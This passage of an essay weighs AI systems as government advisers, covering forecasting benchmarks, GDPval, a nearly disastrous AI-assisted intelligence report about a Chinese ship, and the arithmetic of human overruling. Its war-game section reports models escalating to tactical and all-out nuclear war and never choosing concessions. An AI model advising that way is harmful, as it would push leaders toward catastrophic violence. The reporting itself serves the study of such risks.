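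Humans have had a clearer lead on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The quarterly contests involved models that are now old. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions, so many of the people it beat had answered fewer.

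The best AI systems therefore seem about as accurate as a very good individual forecaster, though perhaps less accurate than a team of them. Few governments get advice of that quality. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported on political and economic forecasts that 284 experts had made over many years. As a group, the experts did little better than chance and were less accurate than simple statistical rules. No cabinet has been tested on ForecastBench, but most ministers would probably score worse than Cassi's system.

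### Policy recommendations

A recommendation is harder to score than a forecast. Testers can ask experts whether it is good, or wait to see what happens when someone follows it.

In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals compared AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. A few of these were government jobs, such as compliance officer and social worker. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did at least as well as the human professional in 70.9% of the tasks. But the tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary documents, and none involved choosing a national policy. The graders also judged the documents without seeing the results of acting on them, and a persuasive plan can still lead to a bad result.

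An older study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4's predictions with the actual results of 70 US survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, as good as or better than that of human forecasters. But the experiments measured how people answered questions, and a policy usually has to change what people do.

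Governments could run a better test themselves, because they already try some policies on randomly chosen groups. Before a trial of three kinds of help for unemployed people, for instance, an AI system and the responsible officials could separately predict how many people in each group would find work. The trial would have to end after the model's training data was collected, since otherwise the data might include the results.

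### Simulated nuclear crises

Crises are the hardest area to test safely, so researchers use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

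| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times after a simulated accident |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. An adviser that behaved like these models would not have suggested the concession that helped to end the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey.

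GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often when a game had a deadline, in all of its games with one compared with 17% of those without. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record of bluffing, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. A government that tested an adviser only in calm scenarios could similarly misjudge how it would behave under pressure.

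No people played these games, so they don't show whether a human leader would have been more careful. History suggests one would have been, since no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Reid Pauly found in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) that American officials and experts were reluctant to use them even in war games. But Payne's models were playing leaders with assigned personalities, some inclined to take risks, in a contest with winners and losers. A model advising a real president might be more cautious than one told to play a president.

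Earlier studies, which tested models that are now old, had similar results. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described, much like the chatbots in the South Korean dispute.

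### What the tests leave out

Someone has to define success for each of these tests. This is possible for ForecastBench because a ceasefire, for example, either holds or fails. In Payne's games, success depended largely on territory, so a leader who gave up an island to prevent a nuclear war would have moved closer to losing, even though many voters would call that leader a success. No benchmark can have an agreed answer to whether a country should accept more refugees or spend more on pensions, because people disagree about the goal as well as the facts.

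The other obstacle is the time it takes to see the results of a policy. A model released this spring can be scored only on what has happened since, while a new road may take twenty years to change where people live and work. By then the ministry will have replaced the model many times. Testers can ask a new model about old decisions instead, but its training data probably includes how they turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome is not equivalent to testing a model that really doesn't know it. Good short-term forecasts are still some evidence of good judgement, but they can't show that a model's advice on pensions will prove sound twenty years later.

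### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI advice can also fail in practice in ways that tests don't cover. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the intelligence report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. Their account relies on four unnamed sources.

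According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo list to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

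Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board and seize the ship when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that it came partly from a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

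The AI had very little formal power here, since it was only a research tool and its answer had to pass through several people before it could affect the ship. But the standard report format hid the claim's source, and the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI-generated information, as Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Officials found the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence. If the analyst had labeled the cargo identification as a chatbot's and attached the cargo list, the first reader could have checked it.

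Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. AI now lets one analyst produce an official-looking report in much less time, but checking it takes as long as before.

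### When a human has the last word

The usual remedy is to let AI recommend and a human decide, but this often works less well than relying on whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

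The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The people could not tell when the AI was wrong, so they often overruled it when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. These people knew enough about birds to recognise when to accept the AI's answer.

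A calculation shows how much this ability matters. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a firm qualifies for a tender, and gets 900 right. If an official picks 20% of the decisions at random and overrules them, the official will reverse about 180 right answers and correct only about 20 errors. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 74%.

A much better official might catch 80 of the 100 errors, but the other 120 of the 200 overruled answers were right, so accuracy is still only 86%. Even an official who catches all 100 errors can only match the AI at this rate, because the other 100 overruled answers were right.

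| How the official overrules the AI | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| In 20% of cases, at random | 20 | 180 | 74% |
| In 20% of cases, catching most errors | 80 | 120 | 86% |
| In 20% of cases, catching every error | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| In 10% of cases, mostly on errors | 80 | 20 | 96% |

In general, if a is the AI's accuracy, o the share of decisions the official overrules and q the share of those that were really errors, then

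final accuracy = a + o × (2q − 1)

The official improves the result only if q is above one half. This gets harder as AI improves and its errors become rarer. It is harder still with five bids to choose from, because an official who correctly rejects the AI's choice may pick another wrong firm. An official who never overrules the AI, perhaps because of automation bias, neither raises nor lowers its accuracy.

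Experiments published since those Vaccaro and colleagues collected mostly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%, partly because they left out important details. A minister who describes a problem incompletely to an AI adviser could get equally poor results, even from an excellent model.

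Results are more encouraging in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate. This doesn't show that people improve the AI's own forecasts.

The models in these experiments are old, so the exact numbers no longer matter much. The arithmetic still holds for better models, and it suggests that officials should overrule the AI mainly when they have information the AI lacks, such as that a firm's chief engineer resigned yesterday. They could also write down their own view before seeing the AI's advice, then check over time whether they tend to be right when they disagree with it.

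When an official and an AI system both estimate a number, always averaging the two estimates can work better than letting the official choose between them. Suppose each is typically wrong by €10 million about the cost of a road, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the same formula as for the 100 local offices, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about €8.7 million. Averaging works best when the two are about equally accurate. If the official is much less accurate, a plain average can be worse than the AI's estimate alone.

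In the calculation for yes-or-no decisions, every error is also equally bad and the official has only two options. The officials in the ship case could also wait and check. Reading the cargo list might have delayed the boarding by an hour, while boarding the wrong ship might have started a war. A check like that is worth making even if nine reports in ten are correct. A person who would lower the AI's accuracy on a thousand ordinary decisions can therefore still add a lot of value by stopping a few dangerous ones.

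### Who can correct an error, and how quickly

AI can also audit decisions that officials have already made, comparing each one with the file and flagging possible mistakes, much as corruption-detection tools flag suspicious contracts. Suppose officials get 150 of 1,000 awards wrong, and the system flags 80% of the wrong awards and 10% of the right ones. Officials then have to review 205 files again, of which 120 contain a real mistake. They would still miss the 30 wrong awards that the system didn't flag, but a right decision would become wrong only if an official changed it because of a false alarm.

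The main difference between the roles is what has already happened by the time someone notices an error.

| Role of the AI | Example of an error | Who can correct it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends a firm that is about to go bankrupt | The minister, or an aide who checks the sources | Before the contract is signed, if anyone checks |
| Auditor of human decisions | Flags an honest award | The official who made the award, by showing the evidence | Usually within days |
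| Auditor of human decisions | Misses a bad award | A human auditor, a losing bidder or a journalist | After months or years, if ever |
| Decider (AI governor) | Awards the contract to the wrong firm | A court or appeal body for that contract, and the operator for later ones | Months for the contract; possibly hours for later ones, once the operator accepts that there is an error |

The operator of an AI governor can correct its later decisions in every office at once, but that doesn't undo the first error, and Robodebt's managers put off such a correction for years. If an AI governor had ordered the boarding of the Chinese ship, the crew would have had nobody to appeal to before the soldiers arrived.
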